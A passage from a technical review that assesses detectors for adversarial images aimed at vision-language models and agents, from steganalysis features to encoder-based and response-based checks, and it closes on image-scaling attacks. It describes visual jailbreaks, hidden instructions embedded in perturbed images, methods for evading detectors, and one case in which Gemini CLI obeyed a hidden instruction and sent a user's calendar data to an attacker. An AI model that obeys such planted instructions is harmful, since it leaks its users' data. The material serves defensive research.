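*FeatureLens* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested VLM attacks with budgets of 16, 32 and 64 grey levels, or about 0.06, 0.13 and 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale. If the MNIST results for the ordinary classifier carried over, the detector would miss most attacks at the lowest budget and catch them all at the highest. If the results for the retrained classifier carried over instead, it would miss nearly all attacks at all three budgets. Neither comparison is safe, because a digit on a blank background is unusually easy to predict, while a photograph has texture and sensor noise that raise the scores of harmless images too. But a photograph also has far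 more pixels, which makes its statistics more reliable.

### SPAM and the spatial rich model

Later steganalysts replaced the single score with hundreds or thousands of measurements, called features, and trained a classifier to find the combinations that distinguish altered images from clean ones. Liu and colleagues tested two such feature sets on adversarial perturbations.

The smaller set is SPAM (subtractive pixel adjacency matrix), which Pevný, Bas and Fridrich published in 2010. It starts from the differences between adjacent pixels. Suppose five pixels in a patch of sky have the values 120, 120, 121, 121 and 121. Subtracting each pixel from the one before it gives 0, −1, 0 and 0. A perturbation that moves every pixel by one grey level might change the row to 121, 119, 120, 122 and 120, with differences of 2, −1, −2 and 2.

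SPAM records how likely each difference is to follow each pair of preceding differences. In the sky of a clean photograph, a small difference tends to follow two other small ones. The perturbation makes zigzags such as −1, −2, 2 more common. SPAM uses only differences from −3 to 3, so there are 7 × 7 × 7 = 343 possible sequences of three. The software calculates these probabilities in eight directions, then averages the four horizontal and vertical results separately from the four diagonal ones, which gives 2 × 343 = 686 features.

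The spatial rich model (Fridrich and Kodovský, 2012) has 34,671 features. It uses 45 predictors because no single one suits every part of a picture. At the edge of a roof, a pixel may have a residual of 40 when predicted from the pixel beside it but only 1 when predicted from the pixel below. Some predictors therefore take the smallest or largest of up to five residuals. Here the smallest is 1, so the edge doesn't hide the noise. The software then rounds each residual to one of a few levels and counts how often each combination of four adjacent residuals occurs. Five levels would allow 5⁴ = 625 combinations for each kind of residual, which is why the model has so many features.

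Liu and colleagues took 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled collection, and made an attacked copy of each. They used 25,000 for training, 5,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. Two of their four attacks, FGSM and IGSM, limit the change to each pixel to a fixed maximum, here between 2 and 8 grey levels. The other two, DeepFool and C&W, search for the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel the image. Each cell in the table gives the true positive rate, then the false positive rate.

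| Attack | SPAM | Spatial rich model | Enhanced rich model |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, budget 2 | 94.3% / 5.1% | 97.9% / 2.4% | 98.1% / 1.9% |
| FGSM, budget 8 | 97.1% / 2.9% | 99.0% / 1.1% | 99.4% / 0.7% |
| IGSM, budget 2 | 94.1% / 6.0% | 97.0% / 3.3% | 97.2% / 2.9% |
| DeepFool | 84.8% / 14.5% | 94.9% / 5.6% | 95.3% / 5.0% |
| C&W | 67.8% / 30.4% | 90.9% / 11.9% | 93.4% / 7.7% |

The enhanced version gives more weight to the pixels that an attack is most likely to change. To find them, the defender runs simulated attacks on the classifier, which requires access to its internals. An operator who rents a closed VLM doesn't have that access, so the plain versions are more relevant to agents.

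These are very good results, but Liu and colleagues trained and tested each detector on the same attack. They suggest that a defender who doesn't know which attack to expect could run a series of detectors, one for each major attack, but this would produce more false alarms. Based on the budget-2 figures for FGSM and IGSM, the four plain rich-model detectors together would flag between 12% and 23% of harmless images, depending on how much their false alarms overlapped.

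### Unfamiliar and adaptive attacks

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *AED-PADA*, tested Liu and colleagues' method on seven newer attacks absent from its training, all limited to changes of at most 2 grey levels. On ImageNet photographs, with half the test images clean, a detector trained on a single attack averaged 84.5% accuracy overall and 65.1% on the hardest attack. Training on several attacks raised the overall average to 93.4%, so much of the loss in accuracy came from training on only one attack.

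The budget matters less if the test perturbations are stronger than those in training. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs, detectors trained at a budget of 2 scored 67.8% at a budget of 1, 85.2% at 2, 90.0% at 4 and 90.4% at 8.

Accuracy fell far more when the kind of image changed. When Peng and colleagues trained the method on CIFAR-10 and tested it on SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, its accuracy was 53.2%, barely above chance. When they trained it on SVHN and tested it on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 78.2%. Liu and colleagues had warned that their method works poorly on small images, which have too few pixels to fill its frequency tables. But size can't be the whole explanation, because the images in both collections are 32 × 32 pixels and the method did reasonably well when trained and tested on the same collection.

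Peng and colleagues' own detector is a neural network that receives the picture and the output of three filters from the rich model. It averaged 99.7% on the same seven attacks on ImageNet. The filters may contribute little to this result, since adding them raised accuracy only from 90.8% to 91.5% on CIFAR-10 and from 92.2% to 92.8% on SVHN, averaged over two classifiers.

None of these attacks tried to avoid the detector. Liu and colleagues left open how an attacker might do so, and suggested that their method would be hard to attack directly because it isn't a neural network. In *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) tested an adaptive attack against their reimplementation of the SPAM detector. The attack succeeded 98.8% of the time when the detector was set to a false positive rate of 5%. Bryniarski,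 Hingun and colleagues didn't test the rich model.

### SRNet

With SPAM and the rich model, people choose the features, and software then trains a classifier on them. *Defining Cost Function of Steganography with Large Language Models* (2025) describes this separation as a weakness because it limits how well a detector can adapt to realistic conditions. SRNet, a deep neural network, learns the features and the classifier together from pairs of clean and altered images. Image classifiers normally merge neighbouring values, which is fine for recognizing a dog but erases faint noise, so networks built for steganalysis tend to avoid this merging.

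Bonnet, Furon and Bas (2020), in *Adversarial Images through Stega Glasses*, used SRNet first to defend a classifier and then as a detector to evade. They trained it on 15,651 pairs of ImageNet photographs and attacked copies, using only FGSM, the crudest of their four attacks. They compared it with the rich model and a colour version of the rich model. These are the true positive rates at a false positive rate of 5%:

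| Attack | Rich model | Colour rich model | SRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.0% | 83.3% | 93.5% |
| PGD | 65.0% | 81.2% | 93.3% |
| C&W | 68.8% | 83.6% | 94.5% |
| DDN | 79.5% | 91.9% | 94.8% |

SRNet was trained on only one attack but detected the three others equally well. PGD fooled the classifier 88.0% of the time but fooled both the classifier and SRNet only 5.9% of the time.

Bonnet and colleagues say they could not reproduce Liu and colleagues' results with the rich model, which did much worse in their tests. They suggest that their attacks may have been finer, or that the difference may come from rounding, since an attack computes fractional pixel values but an image file stores whole numbers. For FGSM, finer attacks seem the more likely explanation. Liu and colleagues' smallest FGSM perturbation moved pixel values by 2 grey levels, which is already a whole number. Bonnet and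 colleagues stopped increasing the perturbation as soon as it worked, and the typical change (the root mean square) was only about 0.7 levels.

They then used ideas from steganography to make PGD perturbations harder to detect. Two of the three techniques had only a modest effect, and SRNet still detected 83% to 86% of the attacked images. The third lowered SRNet's detection rate from 93.3% to 44.2% in one setting and 20.7% in another. The colour rich model's detection rate fell from 81.2% to as little as 3.8%, which is below its 5% false positive rate, so in that case it was more likely to flag a clean photograph than an attacked one.

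The attack fools the classifier 88.2% of the time and SRNet detects it 20.7% of the time, so it fools both 69.9% of the time (88.2% × (1 − 0.207)). The paper's text reports 69.9% for the setting *d* = 2, but that figure fits the results for *d* = 4. For *d* = 2, the same calculation gives 49%.

The less detectable perturbations were also larger. The typical change per pixel value rose from about 0.2 to 0.6 grey levels, which people still couldn't see. Larger perturbations leave stronger traces within a given kind of attack, but this doesn't hold when the attacker also controls where the changes go.

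Bonnet and colleagues conclude that steganography benefits the attacker more than the defender. That may be too strong, because they tested only a fixed detector and left retraining SRNet on the new images to future work. A result from ordinary steganography suggests that retraining could help. In *StegGNN* (2026), SRNet needed at least 100 pairs of clean and altered images to exceed 95% accuracy on a new method of hiding messages. However, a defender would first have to obtain such pairs, and the attacker could then adapt to the retrained detector, as forgers have usually done.

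### Evidence from VLM inputs

All the detection results so far concern attacks on image classifiers, most of which are now outdated. Nobody seems to have published a test of SPAM, the rich model or SRNet on images perturbed to steer a VLM. It is not unreasonable to assume that they would detect such images, but this is still an assumption.

The main argument for it is that these detectors examine only the picture, so it shouldn't matter much which network the attacker targeted. Peng and colleagues' results support this for two classifiers, ResNet-18 and VGG-16. Liu and colleagues' method was 82.9% accurate on attacks against VGG-16 when trained on attacks against ResNet-18, compared with 83.6% when trained on attacks against VGG-16. It lost no accuracy in the other direction. But a VLM's visual encoder differs more from these classifiers than they do from each other, and an attack that has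 to produce a particular action may need a different kind of perturbation from one that only has to cause a mistake.

The perturbations in published VLM attacks are also often larger, which should help the detector. *FeatureLens* comes closest to a direct test. Yang and colleagues' detector computes 51 statistics from an image, mostly about its frequency content and brightness gradients, and gives them to a small classifier. None of these statistics is among the steganalysis features described above, but the approach is similar. The attack was a visual jailbreak, in which a perturbed image gets a VLM to comply with requests it should refuse. The test used 500 clean photographs and 500 attacked ones for each perturbation budget.

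| Perturbation budget | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 16/255 | 86.8% | 0.930 |
| 32/255 | 92.4% | 0.958 |
| 64/255 | 94.8% | 0.970 |
| No limit | 98.2% | 0.987 |

So image statistics can reveal at least one kind of VLM attack without any access to the VLM. But 86.8% is too low for screening the images an agent receives. If the errors fell equally on clean and attacked images, the detector would flag about 13 of every 100 clean ones. It is also unclear how well the detector handles unfamiliar attacks on VLMs, because the paper describes it as pre-trained but also splits the jailbreak images into a training set and a test set. Yang and colleagues didn't test the detector against an attacker who knew about it.

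A second recent study, *Stego Battlefield*, uses real steganalysis detectors, but on hidden messages. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid harmful pictures and instructions in photographs and ran eight detectors on the results, including SRNet and a version of the rich model. One threat they consider is an image that carries a hidden instruction to a VLM or an agent. They measured how accurately a decoder recovered the instruction, not whether a VLM obeyed it.

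When training and test images matched, the best two detectors, StegNet and SiaStegNet, had an average F1 of about 0.97 on hidden text in the ALASKA#2 photographs. The rich model averaged 0.58, which is lower than the 0.67 a detector would have scored by flagging every image, since half the test images were clean. SRNet's score ranged from 0.46 to 0.99 depending on the hiding method, which makes it harder to rely on Bonnet and colleagues' steady 93% to 95%.

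Detectors often did much worse when the hiding method changed. SiaStegNet, trained on one method of hiding text, had an F1 of 0.98 on that method but 0.03 or less on the four others, where it missed nearly all of the altered images. Another network, Yedroudj-Net, fell from an F1 of 0.98 to 0.01 on one method of hiding pictures when only the source of the cover photographs changed.

It isn't obvious how much of this applies to perturbations. In Bonnet and colleagues' tests, SRNet trained on one classifier attack also detected three others, perhaps because such attacks resemble one another more than hiding methods do. The sensitivity to the source of the images is probably the bigger worry, because it also appeared in Peng and colleagues' tests on actual perturbations. An agent's inbox mixes phone photographs, scans, product pictures and screenshots, all with different noise, and a detector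 trained on one collection of photographs may be wrong about the rest.

Images also reach agents differently than they reached the classifiers in these experiments. Both Bonnet and colleagues and Peng and colleagues used ImageNet pictures of 224 × 224 pixels, the size the classifier takes, so the detector examined exactly the pixels that the attacker had changed. An attacker who sends a larger picture to an agent may have to make the perturbation survive shrinking and compression. Those operations mostly remove fine detail, so what survives is likely to vary more slowly from pixel to pixel, and residuals respond weakly to slow changes. A perturbation confined to a small part of the picture is another difficulty, because SPAM and the rich model collect their statistics over the whole image, and a patch of 56 × 56 pixels makes up only 1/256 of a picture of 896 × 896. Running the detector on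 one tile at a time would help, but it would also create more chances for a false alarm.

Perturbations could be easier or harder to detect in screenshots than in photographs. The white background of a web page has residuals of exactly zero, so even a perturbation of one grey level would stand out there. But an attacker who can only upload a picture to the page doesn't control the background, and the picture may be a photograph with enough noise to hide a perturbation. Compression also leaves faint ripples around letters, which a detector trained on photographs could mistake for a perturbation.

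Some newer detectors do not need to define what normal noise looks like. For example, *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) examines how strongly a vision-language model associates the image with a fixed set of text prompts.

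## Detectors that use frequency content or the model's own responses

### Self-interpreting images

Researchers have tested several newer detectors on self-interpreting images, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*. Each image carries an adversarial perturbation that slants a VLM's answers while keeping them relevant to the picture. Asked how the fall shown in a share price chart might affect investors, LLaVA normally answered that it could hurt their confidence. Given a perturbed copy of the chart, it called the fall an opportunity to buy at a lower price. A user would probably notice a fixed, irrelevant answer, so the perturbation has to leave the model able to answer ordinary questions about the image.

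Zhang and colleagues tried twelve hidden instructions on MiniGPT-4, LLaVA and InstructBLIP, changing pixels by up to 32 grey levels, and success varied a lot. LLaVA answered in Spanish 21% of the time when the image carried the instruction, compared with 1% when a user typed it. The three models included the attacker's web address in 22% to 31% of answers. But LLaVA used the intended negative tone only 5% of the time, hardly more than the 3% for clean images. A test set made this way can therefore contain perturbed images that don't steer the model.

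Perturbations computed on MiniGPT-4 also worked on other open models but had little effect on GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues tested models that answer questions and left agents that act on an image to future work.

They then tried three treatments that might remove the perturbation before MiniGPT-4 received the image. The most elaborate, DiffPure, uses an image generator to redraw the picture without the noise. They also tested an adaptive version of the attack, which adds a visible patch. The table gives the share of answers with the intended positive tone, then with the intended negative tone. For clean images, these shares were 18% and 16%.

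| Treatment | Original attack | Version with a visible patch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 33% | 54% / 33% |
| JPEG compression | 23% / 10% | 52% / 26% |
| Gaussian noise | 66% / 32% | 55% / 32% |
| DiffPure | 23% / 11% | 25% / 18% |

Zhang and colleagues write that all three treatments block the original attack, but in their results Gaussian noise did not. They also conclude that an adaptive attacker can get around the treatments. This is clearly true of JPEG compression, but DiffPure kept the rates for even the patch version close to those for clean images.

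If mild compression can undo a perturbation, altering an attacked image should change the model's vectors more than altering a clean one. Zhang and colleagues tested this by compressing, blurring, flipping or otherwise slightly changing copies of images. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The similarity between an image and its altered copies averaged 0.86 for clean images and 0.61 for attacked ones on MiniGPT-4, and 0.50 and 0.31 on InstructBLIP. On LLaVA the averages were 0.45 and 0.40, with standard deviations of about 0.17 and 0.15, so the two groups largely overlap. After colour changes, LLaVA's vectors changed less for attacked images than for clean ones.

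### The Fourier score in DE-FIVE

In *DE-FIVE*, Zhong, Sharma and colleagues (2026) combine a forensic score, calculated from the pixels alone, with a score that requires access to the model's visual encoder. The forensic part starts with a Fourier transform, which describes an image as a sum of waves. Slow waves have only a few cycles across the picture and form its broad areas of light and shade. Fast waves form edges, texture and noise. For an image *I* of *H* × *W* pixels, the strength of each wave is

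*M*(*u*, *v*) = | Σₓ Σᵧ *I*(*x*, *y*) e^(−2π*i*(*ux*/*H* + *vy*/*W*)) |

where *u* and *v* count the cycles in the two directions. The energy of a group of waves is the sum of *M*². The first feature compares the fast waves with the slow ones:

*R* = *E*(high) / *E*(low)

The low group contains all frequencies within a distance of 8 from zero frequency, which represents average brightness. In a 224 × 224 pixel image, the low group holds about 200 of the 50,176 frequencies, so noise spread evenly over the spectrum falls almost entirely into the high group.

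The ratio also depends on the scene, so a clean photograph can have a higher ratio than a noisy one. As a rough illustration, a photograph with an average brightness of 128, broad variation of 40 grey levels and fine detail of 30, both measured as standard deviations, has a ratio of 30² / (128² + 40²) = 0.05. Random noise of 32 grey levels raises this to (30² + 32²) / (128² + 40²) = 0.11. A clean photograph with the same variation and detail but an average brightness of 64 has a ratio of 0.16.

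Zhong and colleagues expect attacked images to have less energy at high frequencies, because earlier research found this in attacks on image classifiers. The ratio alone is a weak detector, with an AUROC of 0.667 on self-interpreting images made for LLaVA-1.6.

The second feature measures how evenly the image's content is spread over the waves. It first divides each strength by the total, so that the shares *q* add up to 1, and then calculates

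*H*ₛ = Σ *q*(*u*, *v*) log *q*(*u*, *v*)

This is spectral entropy without the usual minus sign. With four waves, equal shares give −1.39, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give −0.17, so the value is closer to zero when a few waves dominate. The paper incorrectly states that more widely spread spectra give values closer to zero.

The forensic score is the average of the two features:

*S*(Fourier) = ½ (*R* + *H*ₛ)

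Fine noise typically raises *R* and lowers *H*ₛ, so the two changes partly cancel when the features are averaged. The average still reached an AUROC of 0.865, compared with 0.832 for the entropy feature alone, though it isn't obvious why averaging helps.

The entropy feature also depends on image size. A perfectly even spectrum scores −10.8 at 224 × 224 pixels and −11.6 at 336 × 336. Zhong and colleagues don't give the image sizes or say whether the clean and attacked pictures went through the same resizing and saving. If the processing differed, the detector may partly have learned to recognize that difference.

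### What access to the encoder adds

The second part of DE-FIVE makes 50 copies of the image, each with a random 99% of it masked. The visual encoder produces vectors for every copy, and the software subtracts the vectors of the full image, *h*(*I*), from the average:

*r*(*I*) = (1/50) Σ *h*(masked copy) − *h*(*I*)

(The text describes an average, but the printed formula omits the division by 50.) The defender does the same for a small set of known attack images and averages the results to get a reference, *r*(ref). The score for a new image is the cosine similarity between *r*(*I*) and this reference, so a high score means the image resembles known attacks.

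Zhong and colleagues attribute the result to the fragility of perturbations, whose influence fades when most of the picture is missing. That may be right, but copies with only 1% of the picture left can't differ much from one photograph to another, so *r*(*I*) probably depends mainly on the vectors of the full image. *r*(*I*) also uses the direction of the difference, whereas the comparison by Zhang and colleagues used only its size. This could explain why DE-FIVE works on a LLaVA model and that comparison didn't, although the two teams used different versions of LLaVA.

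The final score is a weighted sum:

*S* = *α* *S*(Fourier) + (1 − *α*) *S*(encoder)

The weight *α* is 0.2 for hidden instructions and 0.1 for jailbreaks. The table shows the AUROC of each part on LLaVA-1.6.

| Score | What it needs | Hidden instructions | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy ratio | Image | 0.667 | 0.650 |
| Entropy feature | Image | 0.832 | 0.843 |
| Fourier score | Image | 0.865 | 0.873 |
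| Encoder score, 32 known attacks | Image and encoder | 0.922 | 0.929 |
| Encoder score, 64 known attacks | Image and encoder | 0.947 | 0.950 |
| Fourier and encoder, 32 known attacks | Image and encoder | 0.954 | 0.952 |

The detector wrongly ranks about 13 of every 100 pairs of an attacked and a clean image without the model, and about 5 with it. Most of the detector's accuracy comes from the encoder, and collecting 32 more known attacks helps almost as much as adding the Fourier score.

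DE-FIVE's results with two untrained features probably understate what forensic measurements can do alone. FeatureLens, which uses a trained classifier, reached an AUROC of at least 0.930 on jailbreak images, though the comparison is loose because the two studies used different images.

### How strong the evidence for DE-FIVE is

The hidden-instruction test used 300 attacked images and only 25 clean ones, from the image set that Du, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) used in *VLMGuard*. With 25 clean images, the smallest measurable false positive rate above zero is 4%. A single clean image that scored above all the attacks would lower the AUROC by 0.04, which is more than DE-FIVE's lead of 0.025 over VLMGuard on LLaVA-1.6. Zhong and colleagues paired each image with 20 questions, but this adds no information about DE-FIVE because neither of its scores depends on the question.

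The jailbreak test is more balanced, with 200 clean and 200 attacked images, and its similar results are somewhat reassuring. However, the paper doesn't say whether the 32 known attacks were separate from the test images. Any overlap would inflate the encoder score.

Zhong and colleagues also chose the weights by their performance on the test images. This seems to have done little harm. With a weight of 0.1 for both kinds of attack, the AUROC would be 0.950 for hidden instructions and 0.952 for jailbreaks, so an operator who didn't know which to expect would lose almost no detection performance. A weight of 0.2 for both would lower the jailbreak figure to 0.930, about the same as using the encoder score alone.

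The comparison with other detectors is less reliable. Zhong and colleagues write that they evaluated every method on the same test data, but their figures for VLMGuard and four other detectors are almost identical to those Du and colleagues published two years earlier. One average differs only in the order of its last two digits (73.47 and 73.74). Du and colleagues tested on only five of the clean images and their attacked versions.

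Zhong and colleagues tested DE-FIVE on two models, LLaVA-1.6 and Phi-3-Vision, both from 2024. Its AUROC on Phi-3-Vision was 0.949, so the result isn't specific to one model. But they didn't test an adaptive attacker, and such attackers have defeated many detectors that first looked reliable. An operator also can't calculate the encoder score for a closed VLM.

### Checking the model's answers

Some detectors need only the model's answers. *MirrorCheck* (Fares, Ziu and colleagues, 2024) asks the VLM for a caption, generates a new picture from it with an image generator, and raises an alarm if the cosine similarity between the two pictures' vectors falls below a threshold. If a perturbation makes the model describe a harbour as a cat, the generated picture shows a cat and doesn't match the original.

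In tests with 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked images each, the version of MirrorCheck with randomly chosen generators and encoders was 99% accurate against one attack on BLIP-2, 85% on LLaVA and 67% on MiniGPT-4. These attacks made the models misdescribe the picture, which is the failure MirrorCheck can detect.

Self-interpreting images are designed to avoid that failure. A second model judged about 96% of the answers to such images relevant to both the question and the picture, so a picture generated from the caption should roughly resemble the original. Du and colleagues' tests fit this explanation, with MirrorCheck's AUROC on self-interpreting images only 0.718 for LLaVA and 0.735 for Phi-3.

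Fares and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the whole detection system. With seven or more encoders, the detector was over 98% accurate, but the test used only ten pairs of original and target images. With seven encoders, it was only 91% to 98% accurate against attacks on the same captioning model that weren't designed to evade detection. A detector shouldn't do better against an attacker who is trying to avoid it, so the adaptive attack was probably too weak for the test to be strong evidence of robustness. The full check takes about 15 seconds per image. Using fewer drawing steps reduces this to 1.2 seconds, with a small loss of accuracy.

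*JailGuard* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that makes several slightly altered copies of an input, runs the model on each and measures how much the answers differ. Crafted inputs tend to be fragile, so an attack may work on some copies and fail on others, while the answers to a harmless input should stay much the same.

JailGuard's developers built a test set of 11,000 text and image inputs covering 15 kinds of attack. JailGuard was 82.9% accurate on the image inputs. It normally makes eight copies of each input, but accuracy didn't fall much with four, so each check takes four to eight runs of the model. The developers warn that it may fail on unfamiliar attacks and advise operators to tune it for their own system.

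JailGuard did worse than MirrorCheck on Du and colleagues' self-interpreting images, with an AUROC of 0.666 on LLaVA and 0.718 on Phi-3. One likely reason is that the model's answers are so similar whether or not the attack works. A failed jailbreak produces a refusal instead of harmful text, but when a hidden instruction to be positive fails, the model still describes the same share price in a slightly different tone.

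Comparing an agent's proposed actions might make more sense than comparing the wording of its responses. If the agent proposes opening an unfamiliar web address after processing one copy of an invoice but not the others, the difference is easy to detect. The operator would have to run the agent on each copy without letting it carry out any of the actions.

### Training a classifier on the model's responses

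VLMGuard uses vectors from inside the language model, after it has processed the image and the question together. Du and colleagues wanted to avoid labelling thousands of examples by hand, so they start with a mixture of unlabelled prompts, most of them harmless. For each prompt *i*, the software takes the vector of the last token and subtracts the average over all prompts, which leaves *f*ᵢ. It then finds the *k* directions *v*ⱼ along which the prompts vary most, and calculates

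*κ*ᵢ = (1/*k*) Σⱼ *λ*ⱼ ⟨*f*ᵢ, *v*ⱼ⟩²

The term in angle brackets is the prompt's distance from the average along one direction, and *λ*ⱼ gives more weight to directions with more variation. The method provisionally labels prompts with high scores "malicious" and the rest "benign", then trains a small classifier on these labels.

The classifier can work well even when most of the training prompts labeled malicious are benign. In a later version of the paper, one training mixture contained 1,281 prompts, of which 6 were malicious. The score labeled 20 prompts as malicious, including 5 of those 6, and the other 15 were benign. The classifier trained on that mixture still reached an AUROC of 0.920.

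On self-interpreting images, VLMGuard's AUROC was 0.929 for LLaVA and 0.921 for Phi-3, far above the scores of MirrorCheck and JailGuard. The training mixture contained only 8 attacks among 800 prompts. As with DE-FIVE, the small number of test images makes the exact figures uncertain.

The later version mostly tests unsafe requests from users rather than instructions from third parties, but unlike most of these papers, it reports results at the low false positive rates that an agent needs. On one benchmark, the detector had an AUROC of 0.944. It caught 74.5% of the malicious prompts at a false positive rate of 1% and 33.3% at 0.1%.

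Du and colleagues also let an attacker with full access to the detector perturb the images, which lowered the AUROC from 0.920 to 0.824. The detector may have stayed this accurate because the attacker couldn't change the text, which often revealed the unsafe request. A version of VLMGuard that used only the text scored 0.797 on the same benchmark, so the attack may have removed most of what the image contributed. When an instruction is hidden in the image, the user's text is harmless and can't help the detector identify the attack.

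VLMGuard adds only 0.25 milliseconds to the VLM's own processing. For closed models, Du and colleagues suggest running it on a separate open model first. This seems reasonable for detecting unsafe requests, which any capable model can interpret, but more doubtful for detecting perturbations, because a perturbation computed for one model may barely affect another model's vectors.

Vashagh and Razavi-Far use a separate model of the CLIP type, which converts images and texts into vectors that can be compared directly. Their detector compares the image with 70 general prompts in seven categories: animal, vehicle, person, food, object, scene and plant. If *z*(*x*) is the image's vector and the rows of *Z* are the prompts' vectors, the response profile is

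*s*(*x*) = *Z* *z*(*x*)

which contains one similarity for each prompt. The software turns this profile into 43 features for a small classifier. Twenty-eight of them describe the strength and spread of the responses within each category. Others measure how far the profile lies from those of clean images, or how much it changes when the software slightly shifts, blurs or adjusts the contrast of the picture.

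Another feature measures whether prompts with similar meanings get similar responses. It is a weighted sum of (*s*ᵢ − *s*ⱼ)² over linked pairs of prompts. Two related prompts with similarities of 0.30 and 0.29 contribute 0.0001 before weighting, while 0.30 and 0.20 contribute 0.01. A perturbation that pushes the image's vector towards the wrong label may make related prompts' similarities diverge even when the model remains confident.

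The stability features help most. In one test, the detector caught 74.1% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5% using mainly the category features, 88.3% after adding stability, and 92.9% with all 43 features. The stability features also account for most of the computing time, because the encoder has to process the original image and three altered copies. This takes about 30 milliseconds per image on an Nvidia A100 processor, compared with 13 for the original alone and 6 for a simple check of the model's confidence.

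Vashagh and Razavi-Far tested five attacks on three collections of small images and three encoders. Four of the attacks change pixel values, and the fifth, Flow, moves parts of the picture slightly. The first two columns of numbers below show the AUROC averaged over the nine combinations of collection and encoder. The last two come from a separate test with one encoder, in which the attacker knew the detector and tried to evade it.

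| Attack | Trained on the same attack | Trained only on PGD | Detector-aware attacker, CIFAR-10 | Detector-aware attacker, STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.979 | – | 0.824 | 0.860 |
| C&W | 0.981 | 0.945 | 0.786 | 0.814 |
| MI-FGSM | 0.978 | 0.950 | – | – |
| Flow | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.769 | 0.841 |
| AutoAttack | 0.984 | 0.968 | – | – |

The detector works well on unfamiliar attacks, better than many of the steganalysis detectors did on unfamiliar images. But simpler methods sometimes beat it. On Tiny-ImageNet with one of the encoders, checking the model's confidence gave a higher AUROC for four of the five attacks. Response profiles are more consistent, though, as the confidence check's AUROC fell as low as 0.583 on STL-10.

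All these attacks make a CLIP model mislabel a picture. The model still classifies a self-interpreting image of a harbour as a harbour, so its responses to "vehicle" and "scene" prompts might hardly change. The stability features might still shift, but Vashagh and Razavi-Far didn't test hidden instructions.

The results against attackers who know about the detector are more useful than most, because they cover several attacks and two image collections, and other detectors were tested the same way. Four detectors based on distances between image vectors had average AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.75, compared with 0.793 for response profiles on CIFAR-10 and 0.838 on STL-10. But an AUROC of 0.793 still means that the detector wrongly ranks about one in five pairs of a manipulated and a clean image.

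## Images that change when they are resized

Most of the detectors described so far examine a picture at one size. But some crafted images look harmless at full size and turn into a different picture when software shrinks them for the model.

### How shrinking can swap the picture

Suppose software shrinks an image from 896 × 896 pixels to 224 × 224, so each output pixel replaces a 4 × 4 block. The simplest method, nearest-neighbour scaling, copies one of the block's 16 pixels and ignores the rest. An attacker who changes only the copied pixels controls the whole output, while a person looking at the full-size image mostly sees the unchanged pixels, which make up fifteen sixteenths of it.

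Area scaling averages all 16 pixels in a block, whereas nearest-neighbour scaling copies only one. If a block is light grey, with a value of 200, and the attacker turns the copied pixel black, nearest-neighbour scaling outputs 0 but area scaling outputs 15 × 200 / 16 = 187.5. To get black from area scaling, the attacker would have to blacken the entire block, which people would notice.

Quiring, Klein and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Preprocessing*, identified this uneven use of pixels as the root cause of the attack. If a method shrinks each side by a factor *β* and combines the pixels in a window *σ* pixels wide, the share of pixels it uses is at most

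*r* ≤ *σ*² / *β*²

The table applies this formula to the methods in OpenCV and TensorFlow, two widely used software libraries.

| Method | Window width | Largest share used, shrinking by 4 | Largest share used, shrinking by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest-neighbour | 1 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Bilinear | 2 | 1/4 | 1/16 |
| Bicubic | 4 | All | 1/4 |
| Area | Same as *β* | All | All |

Bilinear and bicubic scaling also give the pixels in the window unequal weights, which helps the attacker. Pillow, another common library, widens the window as the shrink factor grows, except in nearest-neighbour scaling. In a study with 36 people, participants missed the hidden picture in most attacks on OpenCV and TensorFlow once the factor exceeded 5, but always spotted it in attacks on Pillow's bilinear and bicubic scaling.

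An ordinary screenshot shrinks too little for this attack to work well. The screenshot that Anthropic's standard tier reduces to 1456 × 819 pixels shrinks by a factor of only about 1.3. At that factor, the example attack in *Adversarial Preprocessing* was a visible mixture of both pictures. But an attacker who supplies the image file can make it larger, which raises the factor unless the service limits the size of uploads.

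### From image classifiers to AI products

In *Seeing is Not Believing*, Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced these "camouflage attacks" with a picture of a sheep that became a wolf when shrunk. They also hid a sheep in 935 other pictures and sent them to four cloud services that label images. Baidu, Tencent and Alibaba's Aliyun labelled every picture a sheep or goat, and Microsoft Azure tagged more than 60% as sheep with a confidence above 0.9. Baidu, Tencent and Aliyun confirmed the problem and began work on a fix. Microsoft acknowledged it and discussed possible solutions with the researchers.

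The hidden picture can also contain a written instruction that a VLM can read, which can do more harm than a wrong label. The security company Trail of Bits demonstrated this on commercial products in *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (August 2025). In one demonstration, a user gives a harmless-looking image to Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. The shrunken image contains an instruction, and the agent sends the user's Google Calendar data to the attacker's email address. The attack also worked on Vertex AI Studio, Gemini's web interface and API, Google Assistant on an Android phone, and Genspark, an agent from another company. Trail of Bits gives no success rates, so it is hard to say how reliable the attack was.

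The agent reached the calendar through Zapier, a service that connects applications. Zapier's default configuration for Gemini CLI approved every action automatically, so the data was sent without the user's approval. AllMind AI, a market news site, reports that Google acknowledged the research but considered it a risk only for users who had manually disabled safeguards. That is a reasonable reply about the stolen calendar data, but it doesn't address the mismatch between the full-size image and the smaller version the model received, which didn't depend on this setting. Gemini CLI showed no preview, and Vertex AI Studio showed the user the full-size image instead of the smaller one.

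Newer VLMs accept larger images, but this doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Shape and Substance* (2026) describes how models such as LLaVA-NeXT cut a large image into tiles and add a shrunken overview. A square document becomes 2 × 2 tiles plus the overview, five images in all. Such a model could receive the harmless image in the tiles and the hidden one in the overview, and it isn't obvious which would influence it more.

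### Published detection tests

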